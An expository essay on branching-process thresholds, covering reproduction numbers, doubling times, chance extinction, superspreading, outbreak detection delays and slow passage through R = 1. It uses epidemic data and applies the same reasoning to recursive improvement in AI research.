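# Why early growth above a critical threshold looks negligible, in epidemics and in AI research feedback loops

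## Reproduction numbers, thresholds and the argument in brief

Some processes feed on their own output. Infected people infect others, who pass the infection on in turn. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. AI systems now write some of the code and run some of the experiments that go into later AI systems. Whether such a process grows or dies out depends on how many successors each unit has on average. The critical threshold is one. Above it, the process can grow by itself, and below it, the process dies out unless something outside keeps restarting it.

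Crossing the threshold makes almost no difference at first, though the difference eventually becomes large. Growth just above the threshold is slow and usually begins from a small number of units, so for some time the totals look much as they would have just below it. COVID-19 went through such a period early in 2020, and several papers from 2026 treat AI research as a process that could do the same. Most of the vocabulary comes from epidemiology and is easiest to learn using infections as the example.

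### Four rounds below and above one

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes in the next round. Suppose 100 people in a large city catch a new virus, and each round of infection takes five days. The table shows the outbreak over four rounds, for R = 0.8 and R = 1.2. Each entry is the one above it multiplied by R.

| Round | Day | New infections at R = 0.8 | New infections at R = 1.2 |
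|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 80 | 120 |
| 2 | 10 | 64 | 144 |
| 3 | 15 | 51 | 173 |
| 4 | 20 | 41 | 207 |

After 20 days, the outbreak at R = 0.8 has infected 336 people and is dying out. The outbreak at R = 1.2 has infected 744, and its latest round of infections is about twice the size of the first. On day 5, though, there were 80 new infections in the first outbreak and 120 in the second. A city that tested one patient in ten would have found 8 cases or 12, too small a difference to conclude much from.

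A process is subcritical when R is below one and supercritical when R is above one. Subcritical infections are common. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) estimates an R of about 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42) for monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984, when people caught the virus from animals and sometimes passed it to one another. Each introduction from an animal started a short "stuttering chain" of human cases that then stopped.

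It is easy to work out how long such chains are on average. The starting case counts as 1, the first round adds R cases, the next adds R², and so on, which gives

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

One starting case leads to 2 cases in total, including itself, at R = 0.5, and to 10 at R = 0.9. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives the same expression for the mean size of an outbreak that cannot sustain itself. For the outbreak in the table at R = 0.8, the multiple is 5, so the 100 original infections would lead to about 500 in total before the virus disappeared.

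R is an average, so it can hide a lot of variation. If 100 people cause 120 infections, 88 of them might infect nobody while the other 12 infect ten people each. R also changes over time. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* (Pellis, Birrell and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the basic reproduction number, which applies to a new pathogen in a population with no immunity and ordinary habits, from the effective reproduction number, which applies under current conditions. The effective number is the one that can cross a threshold, and "R" on its own refers to that number. It rises when people mix more, when vaccination coverage drops or when a pathogen adapts to human hosts, and it falls as immunity builds.

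The pre-threshold period is the time when R is rising towards one. The early supercritical period begins when R passes one and lasts until the growth is noticeable against everything else going on.

### Generation time and doubling time

R measures the number of successors but not how long they take to appear. As Pellis and colleagues note, looking at an epidemic generation by generation leaves out time. The missing quantity is the generation time, T, the average time from one infection to the infections it causes. *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* describes it as the link between the reproduction number and the speed at which a disease spreads.

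Doubling time is the usual way to express that speed. If every round takes exactly T days, then R = e^(rT), where r is the growth rate per day, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by r. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses in the Netherlands, uses both formulas. For the outbreak at R = 1.2 with five-day rounds, the formulas give a doubling time of 19 days. With ten-day rounds and the same R, the doubling time is 38 days, so R alone does not determine how fast an outbreak grows.

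*Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* (Ackland, Ackland and colleagues, 2022) uses another common formula, which sets the growth rate equal to (R − 1)/T. For the same outbreak, it gives growth of 4% a day and a doubling time of about 17 days. The answers differ because the fixed-interval formula assumes every transmission occurs exactly five days after the last, while this one matches the simplest textbook model, in which some transmissions come sooner and some later, and the sooner ones start compounding earlier. The gap closes as R approaches 1, and both formulas give zero growth at R = 1, so the choice between them does not change the threshold.

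These formulas hold while nearly everyone is still susceptible, which is a safe assumption in a large city with 744 infections. Much later in an epidemic, fewer susceptible people remain, so R drops even if nothing else changes.

### Relative and absolute growth

An outbreak at R = 1.2 grows by 20% a round at every size, but the absolute increase depends on how many infections the current round contains. A round of 100 infections leads to 20 more in the next round, and a round of 10,000 leads to 2,000 more.

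People who call early growth "negligible" are describing absolute growth. Pellis and colleagues write that in the early phase of an epidemic, infections grow exponentially, but their number does not change very fast in absolute terms. A hospital manager counting beds and an epidemiologist estimating growth rates could look at the same week and reach opposite conclusions about whether anything important was happening, and both could be right about the quantity they were watching.

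Whether an absolute change is noticeable depends on how much the background varies. Suppose the city also has about 10,000 other respiratory infections in every five-day period, and that this number varies by about 500 for reasons unrelated to the new virus. The illnesses look alike, and doctors do not test for the virus. The 20 extra infections in the first round are then too few to distinguish from the background variation, and so are all 207 infections in the fourth. New infections first exceed 500 in round nine, on day 45. The detection level is the size at which growth can be told apart from noise and other causes, here about 500 infections a round. The virus is spreading at the same rate on day 45 as on day 5, and a city with steadier background numbers would have detected it sooner.

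### The argument in four steps

The reasoning about early growth runs as follows.

1. While R is below one, feedback adds only a little to what comes in from outside.
2. When R passes one, nothing jumps.
3. Growth then begins slowly and from a small base.
4. An observer who watches totals therefore notices late, some time after the threshold has gone by.

The argument mixes mathematics with claims about the world within single steps.

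Subcritical feedback adds a finite amount, because the sum 1/(1 − R) is finite whenever R is below one, but that amount can be large. Feedback at R = 0.5 doubles whatever comes in from outside, and feedback at R = 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Feedback therefore adds little before the threshold only if R stays well below one for most of that period, or if very little comes in from outside. Whether either condition holds is an empirical question about the particular process.

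The claim that growth does not jump at R = 1 is easier to defend. At R = 0.99, a round of 100 infections produces 99 in the next round, and at R = 1.01 it produces 101. The growth rate (R − 1)/T therefore goes from slightly negative to slightly positive without a break, provided that R itself changes smoothly, which it may not.

Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated viruses that adapt to human hosts in stages. In their gradual scenario, R went from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.9, then to 2. In their punctuated scenario, the stages were 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 2, so a single adaptation took R from well below one to well above it. The punctuated scenario gave almost no warning. In one simulated run, 6,173 introductions from animals died out before one took hold, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks went beyond two cases. The gradual scenario did give warning, because a virus with an R of 0.9 causes some fairly large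 outbreaks that end by themselves. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe an actual virus. It is harder to tell which scenario applies to a real one. After more than 400 human cases of H5N1 avian influenza, Arinaminpathy and McLean found the pattern of clusters compatible with both.

A sudden jump in R weakens the claim that growth begins slowly, because with R at 2, infections double every round from the start. The number of infections still starts small, since the first adapted virus begins in one person.

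The assumption of a small base can also fail. If a subcritical process has a large and steady supply from outside, it may already be big when R reaches one. A country with 100,000 infections a round would gain 2,000 in the next round at R = 1.02, and people might well notice that at once. "Slowly" therefore depends on R staying close to one for a while, and "from a small base" depends on the history of the process. When both hold, early absolute growth is small because it equals the base multiplied by R − 1.

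How late people notice growth depends mostly on facts outside the mathematics, especially how noisy the background is and what people choose to measure. Estimating R has an advantage over counting totals. Ackland and colleagues call R a leading indicator because it can rise above one long before cases, hospital admissions and deaths reach critical levels. Estimating R also does not require finding every infection. If tests detect a constant share of infections, that share cancels when the count from one round is divided by the count from the previous round, so the ratio is right even though the total is wrong.

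It is less clear how far this advantage extends to the very start of an outbreak. Ackland and colleagues used UK data with on the order of 10,000 positive tests a day, enough to smooth out weekends and random variation. A new outbreak with a few dozen known cases provides too little data for that. Pellis and colleagues add that R can hardly ever be counted directly, because records of who infected whom rarely exist, and that some lag in the estimates is unavoidable. Watching R instead of totals should help people notice growth earlier, but they will still notice it only after the threshold has been crossed.

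### The AI version

Alan Turing (1950) raised the idea that thought might have a critical threshold. He compared minds to atomic piles, as early nuclear reactors were called. An idea put into most human minds, he wrote, gives rise on average to less than one idea in reply, and he asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, it could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He set no condition on how much each machine must improve on the last, and recent papers try to supply one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reads Good's passage as a chain in which each AI system builds its successor,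 and treats the generation time of that chain as a neglected quantity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find. They derive a measure of total feedback that must exceed one for self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate rises with the level of technology even when outside inputs are held fixed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, R_AI, as the feedback that reaches successor systems divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A new virus starts from nothing, whereas AI already improves quickly because companies add computing power, money and human researchers. In AI, the quantity that starts small is the excess over this baseline growth, which is the part of progress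 that the feedback loop adds.

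## Why growth just above the threshold is slow, small and uncertain

### Growth at a constant R

Suppose R stays fixed at some value above one, which real reproduction numbers rarely do for long. An outbreak that starts with N₀ infections then has N₀ × Rⁿ in round n. The number has doubled when Rⁿ = 2, which takes ln 2 / ln R rounds. Each round lasts T, so

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R.

Close to the threshold, ln R is nearly equal to R − 1, which is small, so dividing by it gives a long doubling time. The table shows doubling times for five-day rounds, as in the city outbreak, and for six-month rounds, which might suit a series of AI systems that each help to build the next.

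| R | Rounds per doubling | Doubling time with 5-day rounds | Doubling time with 6-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 14.2 | 71 days | 7.1 years |
| 1.1 | 7.3 | 36 days | 3.6 years |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 8.5 days | 10 months |
| 2 | 1 | 5 days | 6 months |

Raising R from 1.05 to 1.1 is an increase of less than 5%, but it roughly halves the doubling time because it doubles R's distance from the threshold of 1. Adding the same 0.05 to an R of 2 shortens the doubling time by only 3%. Small errors in estimating R therefore affect the predicted doubling time most when R is just above 1.

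The table assumes that every round lasts exactly T. The other formula, (R − 1)/T, comes from the textbook model, in which infectious periods follow an exponential distribution. An infectious person infects others at a steady rate of R/T a day and recovers at a rate of 1/T a day, and the growth rate is the difference between the two. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) shows that this formula and the fixed-interval one, ln R / T, come from a single equation that works for any spread of generation times.

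Many real infections fall between these cases. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a formula for generation times that follow a gamma distribution, a common choice in epidemiology. The growth rate is b(R^(1/a) − 1), where the mean generation time T is a/b and a larger a means the times cluster more tightly around that mean. At a = 1 this reduces to the textbook formula, (R − 1)/T, and as a increases it approaches the fixed-interval formula, ln R / T. In *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021) used a gamma distribution with a mean of 5.5 days and calculated a doubling time of about 14 days at R = 1.3. The textbook formula would give 12.7 days and the fixed-interval formula 14.5.

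Further from the threshold, the choice of formula matters more. Wallinga and Lipsitch used the median growth rate of the 1918 influenza pandemic in 45 American cities, 0.20 a day, and a mean generation time of 2.85 days from a study of Japanese households. The fixed-interval formula gave an R of 1.77 and the textbook formula gave 1.57, while the observed spread of generation times gave 1.73. For hepatitis C, which has a generation time of about 20 years, the fixed-interval formula gave 6.8 and the textbook formula gave 2.9.

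At R = 1.1, by contrast, the doubling times from the two formulas differ by only about 5%. If an outbreak is growing by its own transmission, we can tell from the growth alone that R is above one, even if we know nothing about generation times.

### The time to reach a given size

The same reasoning gives the time an outbreak takes to grow from N₀ infections a round to some larger number V. Setting N₀ × Rⁿ equal to V and solving for n gives

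time to reach V = T × ln(V/N₀) / ln R.

For the city outbreak at R = 1.2, which is detected at 500 infections a round, the formula gives a wait of 44 days. The wait is longer if the outbreak starts smaller, R is closer to one or each round takes longer.

| City outbreak | Days to reach 500 infections a round |
|---|---|
| As before | 44 |
| Starting from 10 infections instead of 100 | 107 |
| R = 1.05 instead of 1.2 | 165 |
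| Ten-day rounds instead of five-day rounds | 88 |
| All three changes together | 802 |

Doubling the generation time always doubles the wait, and halving R − 1 roughly doubles it when R is close to one. The starting number matters less because the wait depends only on its logarithm. A starting number ten times smaller adds 63 days at R = 1.2, whether the detection level is 500 or 5 million.

The time to detection also depends on the logarithm of the detection level. A city that halves its detection level notices the outbreak one doubling time sooner, which is 19 days at R = 1.2 and 71 days at R = 1.05. Better surveillance therefore gains more days when growth is slow.

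A long generation time can also hide strong feedback. An outbreak with R = 1.1 and a generation time of five days doubles every 36 days, and so does one with R = 2 and a generation time of 36 days. The doubling time alone cannot distinguish them, although the second is far above the threshold.

### Halfway to ten million

Suppose an outbreak grows from 10 infections per round to 10 million, in a population large enough for R to stay constant. This millionfold growth takes about 20 doublings. Halfway through, after 10 doublings, there are about 10,000 infections per round, which is 0.1% of the final number.

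At R = 1.1 with five-day rounds, the outbreak takes 725 days to reach 10 million infections a round. After almost a year it has reached only 10,000 a round, so the first year looks flat on a chart with a linear scale. It passes 1% of the final level two-thirds of the way through, and the last doubling, which takes 36 days, adds 5 million infections a round.

The first year looks uneventful only compared with the end of the second, which people living through the first cannot yet see. If the outbreak had stopped at 10,000 infections a round, it would have had about 316 a round halfway through, and the months after that would have looked dramatic.

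### Chance extinction

The calculations so far have used averages, which are reliable for thousands of infections but not for one. Even if R is above one, the first person to catch a new virus may recover without infecting anybody, which ends the outbreak.

Mathematicians model this with a branching process, in which each infected person independently infects a random number of others. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) shows that an epidemic in a large population initially behaves like a branching process, and that the chance that the epidemic stays small equals the chance that the branching process dies out.

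Czuppon and colleagues explain how to find that chance, q. A chain of infections dies out if the first person infects nobody, or infects one person whose own chain dies out, or infects two people whose chains both die out, and so on. If the number of people each person infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, adding up these possibilities gives

q = e^(R(q − 1)).

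One solution is always q = 1, which means certain extinction. When R is above one, there is also a smaller solution, and *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* states the general rule that the smallest non-negative solution is the right one. At R = 1.1, that solution is 0.82, so a chain started by one person has an 82% chance of dying out even though the virus is above the threshold. The chance is 42% at R = 1.5 and 20% at R = 2.

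Just above the threshold, the chance that a chain survives is roughly 2(R − 1) in this model, so it rises gradually from zero, as the growth rate does. At R = 1 every chain eventually dies out, and at R = 1.01 about 98% still do.

Chance matters much less once there are many infections. An outbreak that starts with several people dies out only if all their chains do, so the probability is q raised to the power of the number of people. At R = 1.1, an outbreak that starts with ten people has a 14% chance of dying out. With 100 people, the chance is about four in a billion. The city outbreak, with 100 infections at R = 1.2, was therefore very unlikely to die out by chance, though a virus that has just infected its first person still could.

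### Superspreading

If the number of people each infected person infects follows a Poisson distribution with mean R = 1.5, 22% infect nobody and most of the rest infect one, two or three others. Many diseases spread less evenly. In the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), for example, a few people infected unusually many others (*Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, 2005).

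Epidemiologists often describe such differences with a negative binomial distribution. Its dispersion parameter, k, is smaller when transmission is more concentrated in a few people. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts k at about 0.1, which means that roughly 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of further infections. The table gives the calculated chance that a chain started by one person dies out, for three levels of variation.

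| R | Poisson | k = 1 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82% | 91% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 89% |

With k = 0.1 and R = 1.5, 76% of infected people infect nobody, so most chains of transmission stop almost at once. On average, it would take about 15 introductions of the virus for one to take hold, compared with about two under the Poisson distribution.

*Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* reports the same result from models based on data from several diseases, including SARS and smallpox. With R set at 3, an outbreak was always least likely to die out in the model that treated everyone as equally infectious.

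Superspreading makes failed introductions weak evidence about R. If R were 1.5 and the number of people each case infects followed a Poisson distribution, ten introductions would all die out less than once in 5,000 tries, so ten failures would be strong evidence against that R. With strong superspreading (k = 0.1) and the same R, all ten would die out about half the time.

### Outbreaks that survive

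Chains that escape extinction usually happened to grow quickly at the start, so on average their early growth is faster than R and T alone would suggest. Czuppon and colleagues calculate that the transmission rate of surviving chains is at first 1 + q times the long-run rate, where q is the probability of extinction. At R = 1.1 in the Poisson model, that factor is 1.82, so surviving chains start out roughly as if R were 2. The effect fades as the outbreak grows and extinction becomes unlikely.

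This partly offsets the slow growth near the threshold. It also makes estimates of R from the first few dozen cases too high, because people study only the outbreaks that lasted.

Individual outbreaks still vary widely around the average. In the simulations by Czuppon and colleagues, some surviving chains stayed small for a long time before they grew. *Calculation of Epidemic First Passage and Peak Time Probability Distributions* (2023) therefore uses a probability distribution to describe how long an outbreak takes to become established. An outbreak counts as established when it follows the average growth curve and its chance of having disappeared has levelled off.

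### Measuring R from a short record

Random variation makes R hard to measure near one. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) simulates a general model in which each event, such as an infection or an earthquake, can trigger others. In one run the true R was 1.10, and estimates from the growth rate at three different times were 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32. Each was off by more than 0.10, the distance between the true R and the threshold. In a run with a true R of 1.40, the estimates were 1.37, 1.38 and 1.40.

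The amount of data needed to detect that R is above one rises steeply as R approaches one. Sornette calculates that an observer needs about 2,000 events for an even chance of detecting this at R = 1.05 and about 6,000 at R = 1.03, counting only events that have had time to trigger others. His formula gives about 30 events at R = 1.5. These figures assume that the observer already knows when the period above the threshold began and ended.

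In the city outbreak at R = 1.05, infections would add up to 2,000 after about 14 rounds, or 70 days. If doctors could identify and date every infection, they would then have a 50% chance of showing that R was above one. The number of infections would not reach the detection level until day 165. Measuring R is therefore faster than waiting for the number of infections to reach that level, as Ackland and colleagues argued, but it still takes months near the threshold.

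Finding when R crossed the threshold is even harder. Sornette simulated 200 records in which R rose from 0.65 to 1.35 for eight generation times and then fell back. His method located the end of the period of higher R to within one generation time in 87% of the records, but the start in only 54%, because the first few generations produce few events.

### What sets the detection level

Doctors usually cannot identify every infection with a new virus. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* points out that laboratory tests detect only the pathogens they are designed for, and that a doctor may see nothing unusual in an isolated case. Less specific measures, such as absences from work, change noticeably only after many people have fallen ill.

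In *Rapid detection of pandemic influenza in the presence of seasonal influenza*, Singh, Savill and colleagues (2010) tested how long it takes to notice a pandemic among ordinary seasonal illness. They simulated pandemics with an R of 1.7 and a generation time of three days, and added the cases to real records of flu-like illness from Scottish doctors between 2001 and 2007. They then compared ways of raising an alarm, adjusting each to give the same rate of false alarms.

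One detection method raised an alarm when the rate of illness passed a fixed level. With 1% of pandemic cases reported and false alarms in 1% of weeks, its median detection time was five weeks. With 0.5% of cases reported, it was six. Halving the share of cases reported has the same effect as doubling the detection level, so it should delay detection by one doubling time, or about four days in these simulations. That is roughly consistent with the extra week, since the data are weekly.

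Singh and colleagues' own method compared each week's cases with the previous week's and counted how many regions reported an increase. It took five weeks to detect the pandemic at either level of reporting, or four weeks with 1% of cases reported if false alarms were acceptable in 5% of weeks. But that pandemic had an R of 1.7, well above the threshold. With the same generation time and an R of 1.1, growth to any given size takes 5.6 times as long, so five weeks would become about 28. By then the season would have changed, and the background would have changed with it.

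The level of background illness affects how soon an outbreak is detected. Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018) ran similar tests on England's symptom-monitoring systems in *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems*. The systems detected a simulated influenza outbreak sooner if it began in July than later in the year, presumably because fewer people have colds and flu in summer. They would probably miss an outbreak of cryptosporidiosis, a waterborne disease that causes diarrhoea, if fewer than 1,000 people had symptoms. More sensitive alarms would catch smaller outbreaks, but only about 0.8% of the statistical alarms in England lead to any public health action as it is.

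A rise in cases can also come from outside the process, for example when many infected travellers arrive in the same week. Sornette notes that this could produce the same curve as an R above one, so total case counts are not enough to tell the two apart. The timing of individual cases can help, since infections passed on locally follow earlier ones after a typical delay and imported infections do not. When he fitted both explanations to the simulated data and compared them, his method mistook an outside surge for growth above the threshold less than 1% of the time.

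### Detection with a specific test

A specific test removes most of the background problem, because a single positive result is enough to show that the virus is present. The delay in detection then depends mainly on how many infections get tested. Lv, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases*, model the time from the start of spread to the first detection as random, because it depends on who develops symptoms, who sees a doctor, when screening takes place and how quickly the disease spreads.

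Czuppon and colleagues estimated the delay between the first infection and the first sequenced sample for the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus, which British scientists first found in a sample from 20 September 2020. Identifying a variant requires genetic sequencing. They assumed that testing found about a quarter of infections and that laboratories sequenced 4.2% of those, so each infection had about a 1% chance of revealing the variant. With R at 1.5, the delay averaged 46 days, which puts the first infection in early August.

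By the time of that sample, the variant had infected 159 people on average, but in 5% of the simulations it had infected more than about 476. Most of the uncertainty about the delay came from chance in which infections were sampled and how soon, and less from chance in how the variant spread.

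## How the periods before and after the threshold add up

Every calculation so far has kept R fixed, but real reproduction numbers drift. In a simulation from *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems*, vaccination declines so slowly that R takes about 15 years to reach one. The number of infections at that point depends on what happens during those years, and it determines how much more the outbreak has to grow before anyone notices it.

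A short equation describes such a drift:

dI/dt = ((R(t) − 1)/T) × I + h, with R(t) = 1 + εt.

Here I is the number of current infections, or the level for short, and dI/dt is how fast it changes. The first term is the textbook growth rate, (R − 1)/T, multiplied by the level. The second term, h, is the constant rate at which new chains of infection arrive from outside, for example through infected travellers. Time t is in years from the moment R reaches one, so it is negative before then. R rises by ε each year.

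### Without inflow

If nothing comes in from outside, h is zero and the equation has an exact solution. An outbreak that starts with I₀ infections, t₀ years before the crossing, has

I(t) = I₀ × exp(ε(t² − t₀²)/(2T)).

The level falls until the crossing, because t² is shrinking, and then rises. It returns to I₀ when t² again equals t₀², which happens t₀ years after the crossing.

If an outbreak has 1,000 infections at R = 0.6 and R rises by 0.2 a year, it reaches the threshold of R = 1 after two years. With a generation time of half a year, it shrinks to 449 infections by then and only gets back to 1,000 two years later, when R is 1.4. For those second two years, the outbreak is supercritical but smaller than at the start. After one more year, it has 2,718 infections.

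The symmetry arises because an outbreak at R = 0.9 shrinks at the same rate as an outbreak at R = 1.1 grows. Every week below the threshold therefore needs a matching week above it. *Critical slowing down at a bifurcation* (Tredicce, Lippi and colleagues, 2004) shows this on a chart as one area below the threshold line and one above, and the level recovers when the areas are equal. If R rose twice as fast after the crossing as before it, the upper area would match the lower one sooner, and the outbreak would recover after 1.4 years instead of two.

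Slowing the whole rise does not change the value of R at which the level recovers. At half the speed, R takes four years to reach the threshold and the outbreak takes four more to recover, and R is still 1.4 at the end. But the outbreak shrinks further in between, to 202 infections instead of 449. In general, the lowest level falls exponentially as the rise gets slower (Hsu, 2016, *On Bifurcation Delay*).

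For a virus with five-day rounds, the equation gives an impossible result. With R again rising from 0.6 by 0.2 a year, 1,000 infections would shrink to less than a billionth of one infection by the time R reached one. In reality, the virus would die out long before then, and no outbreak could follow until somebody brought it back.

### Delayed bifurcation

Mathematicians call this late departure delayed bifurcation, bifurcation delay or slow passage. A bifurcation is a point where a system's long-run behaviour changes. De Maesschalck and Schecter write in *The entry-exit function and geometric singular perturbation theory* (2015) that, as far as they know, the effect was first found in research directed by the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin, in systems that start to oscillate at the threshold. For simpler thresholds like the one at R = 1, Denier and Grimshaw, in *Slowly-varying bifurcation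 theory in dissipative systems*, credit Haberman with showing that the transition comes some time after the critical value, and Schecter with proving that a system can remain in the unstable state for a while.

The rule that the two areas must balance is called the entry-exit function. De Maesschalck and Schecter show that it holds even if the growth rate changes sign several times. R could rise above one, fall below it and rise again, and the level would still recover as soon as total growth had made up for total decline. Epidemiologists can use the same function to calculate the time between two waves of an epidemic, when very few people are infected, according to *Slow-fast dynamics in a neurotransmitter release model* (2023).

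Tredicce and colleagues demonstrated the delay with a semiconductor laser. Laser light in a sense reproduces itself, because each particle of light can trigger the release of another. The laser switches on when the driving voltage is high enough for light to be produced faster than it is lost. When the researchers raised and lowered the voltage five times a second, the laser came on and went off at 1.78 volts. At 40,000 times a second, it stayed dark past 1.78 volts on the way up and then jumped to full brightness, but it still went off at 1.78 volts on the way down.

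The slow sweep should have produced a delay too, because without inflow the speed of the rise does not affect the voltage at which the laser comes on. It did not, probably because a laser below its threshold always contains a little stray light, which acts as an inflow. Erneux and Mandel (1986) studied this case in *Imperfect Bifurcation with a Slowly-Varying Control Parameter*, using an equation that also limits how far the level can grow. They found that a long delay requires an inflow that is small compared with the speed of the rise. Random noise also shortens the delay, but only gradually, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the noise intensity (*Effect of additive noise on bifurcation delay*).

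### With a constant inflow

If R stayed fixed below one, a steady inflow would hold the level at hT/(1 − R). At R = 0, when nobody passes the infection on, the level would be hT. Transmission therefore multiplies the level by 1/(1 − R), which is also the average size of a chain. This factor grows without limit as R approaches one.

The steady level and the time needed to reach it, about T/(1 − R) for a generation time T, both grow without limit as R approaches one, so a rising R never produces an infinite level. If T is half a year, the level takes about five years to settle at R = 0.9, but an R rising by 0.2 a year goes from 0.9 to one in six months.

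The actual level at the crossing comes from adding up what is left of earlier inflow. Infections that came in u years before the crossing have shrunk to a fraction exp(−εu²/(2T)) of their original number. With the same half-year generation time and a rise of 0.2 a year, 82% remains of what came in one year earlier, 17% of what came in three years earlier and less than 1% of what came in five years earlier. The sum over all earlier times is half the area under a bell curve, so

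level at the crossing = h × √(πT/(2ε)).

In this example, the square root is 1.98 years, so the level at the threshold equals about two years of inflow. Without transmission, the level would be about a quarter of that, or half a year of inflow.

The table starts the example at R = 0, five years before the crossing. The half-year generation time matches the delay Burtsev assumes between an improvement in AI and its effect on later AI research. The yearly rise of 0.2 is arbitrary.

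| R | Years from the crossing | Level, as a multiple of the level without feedback | Multiple if R stayed fixed, 1/(1 − R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 1 | 7.1 | none |
| 1.4 | 2 | 16 | none |
| 1.6 | 3 | 47 | none |

The level passes 100 about 3.6 years after R crosses the threshold, by which time R has reached 1.7. Counting from R = 0, the level takes 8.6 years to reach 100. More than half of that time passes before the threshold, when only 3% of the increase occurs.

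The curve has no kink at R = 1. The level grows by 40% in the second-to-last year before the crossing, 55% in the last year before it, 80% in the first year after it and 122% in the second. At the crossing, existing infections exactly replace themselves, so all the growth comes from the inflow. Growth therefore doesn't prove that R is above one, because a level fed from outside also grows while R is rising towards one. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion for AI research. In his model, the rate at which small improvements amplify passes smoothly through zero, so a loop that has just become supercritical can look like ordinary acceleration.

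Growth after the threshold starts from the level at the crossing, and feedback has had too little time before then to make that level large. A process that reaches the threshold at four times its original level still needs a 25-fold increase to reach 100 times, and its growth rate from feedback is zero when that increase begins.

### Waiting for a chain that survives

The equation treats inflow as steady, which is reasonable for thousands of travellers but not for a virus that jumps from animals to people once a year. For such a virus, the average level combines many years with no infections and a few with large outbreaks. An outbreak begins only if a newly arrived chain of infection happens to survive, and just above the threshold most chains die out.

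In *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016) calculated how long a major outbreak takes to start once R reaches one. In their model, R rises steadily from one while infections arrive from outside at random. The chance that an infection from outside starts a major outbreak depends on R when it arrives. The waiting time depends on how often these infections arrive, how fast R rises and how unevenly people infect others.

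The table applies this reasoning to an R that rises by 0.2 a year. It assumes moderate variation in how many people each case infects (k = 1), which makes the chance that a chain dies out exactly 1/R.

| Sparks a year | Median wait for the first spark | Median wait for the first spark that survives | R by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 days | 11 months | 1.2 |
| 1 | 8 months | 3.1 years | 1.6 |
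| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 13.5 years | 3.7 |

With ten sparks a year, nearly all the delay comes from their low survival rate. With one every ten years, the delay comes mainly from waiting for a spark, and by the time one arrives, R has often risen enough to give it a good chance of surviving. Superspreading makes the wait longer. With one spark a year, the median wait is 2.2 years if the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, and about 8 years with the strong superspreading estimated for COVID-19 (k = 0.1).

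With half-year rounds, a surviving chain that starts 3.1 years after R passes one needs about another 3.3 years to grow from one infection to 500, or somewhat less because surviving chains tend to grow fast at first. It therefore reaches 500 infections more than six years after R passes one.

Dibble and colleagues compared their formulas with simulated epidemics in populations of 100 to 10,000 people, with infectious periods from 5 to 41 days. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 7,200 combinations of settings. Each run ended at the first major outbreak. An outbreak counted as major only if at least 15% of the population had recovered and 2.5% were infected at once, among other conditions. They measured the delay from when R was expected to reach one to the last moment before that outbreak when no one was infected.

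The formulas generally predicted the simulated delays well. They were least accurate when R rose slowly, sparks were frequent, recovery was fast and populations were small, and the simulated delays tended to be longer than predicted. Dibble and colleagues attribute much of the difference to their strict conditions for a major outbreak. Delays were shorter with more sparks, a faster rise in transmission, larger populations and longer infectious periods. The effect of population size comes partly from the modelling choice to give people in larger populations more contacts, which makes R rise faster.

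Longer delays also led to larger outbreaks. A measles outbreak that happens to start a year after the threshold will be larger on average than one that starts after six months, because R keeps rising during the delay. This holds for one disease in one population, but across diseases a shorter delay can come with a larger outbreak, for example if a longer infectious period makes R rise faster.

The delay makes it hard to work out afterwards when R passed one. Suppose vaccination coverage falls slowly for years and measles then returns. R may have passed one long before the outbreak, when coverage was higher, so the coverage just before the outbreak can be mistaken for the critical value. Restoring the previous year's coverage might still leave R above one.

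### A long record of small effects

The process itself causes a delay. Observers can add to it because most of them expect the future to resemble the past, and effects are small in the years before the threshold.

In the example with steady inflow, an observer at the crossing has five years of data, over which the level rose from 1 to 4. If she assumes it will keep growing by 55% a year, as it did in the last year, she will expect it to reach 19 after another 3.6 years, but it will actually reach 100.

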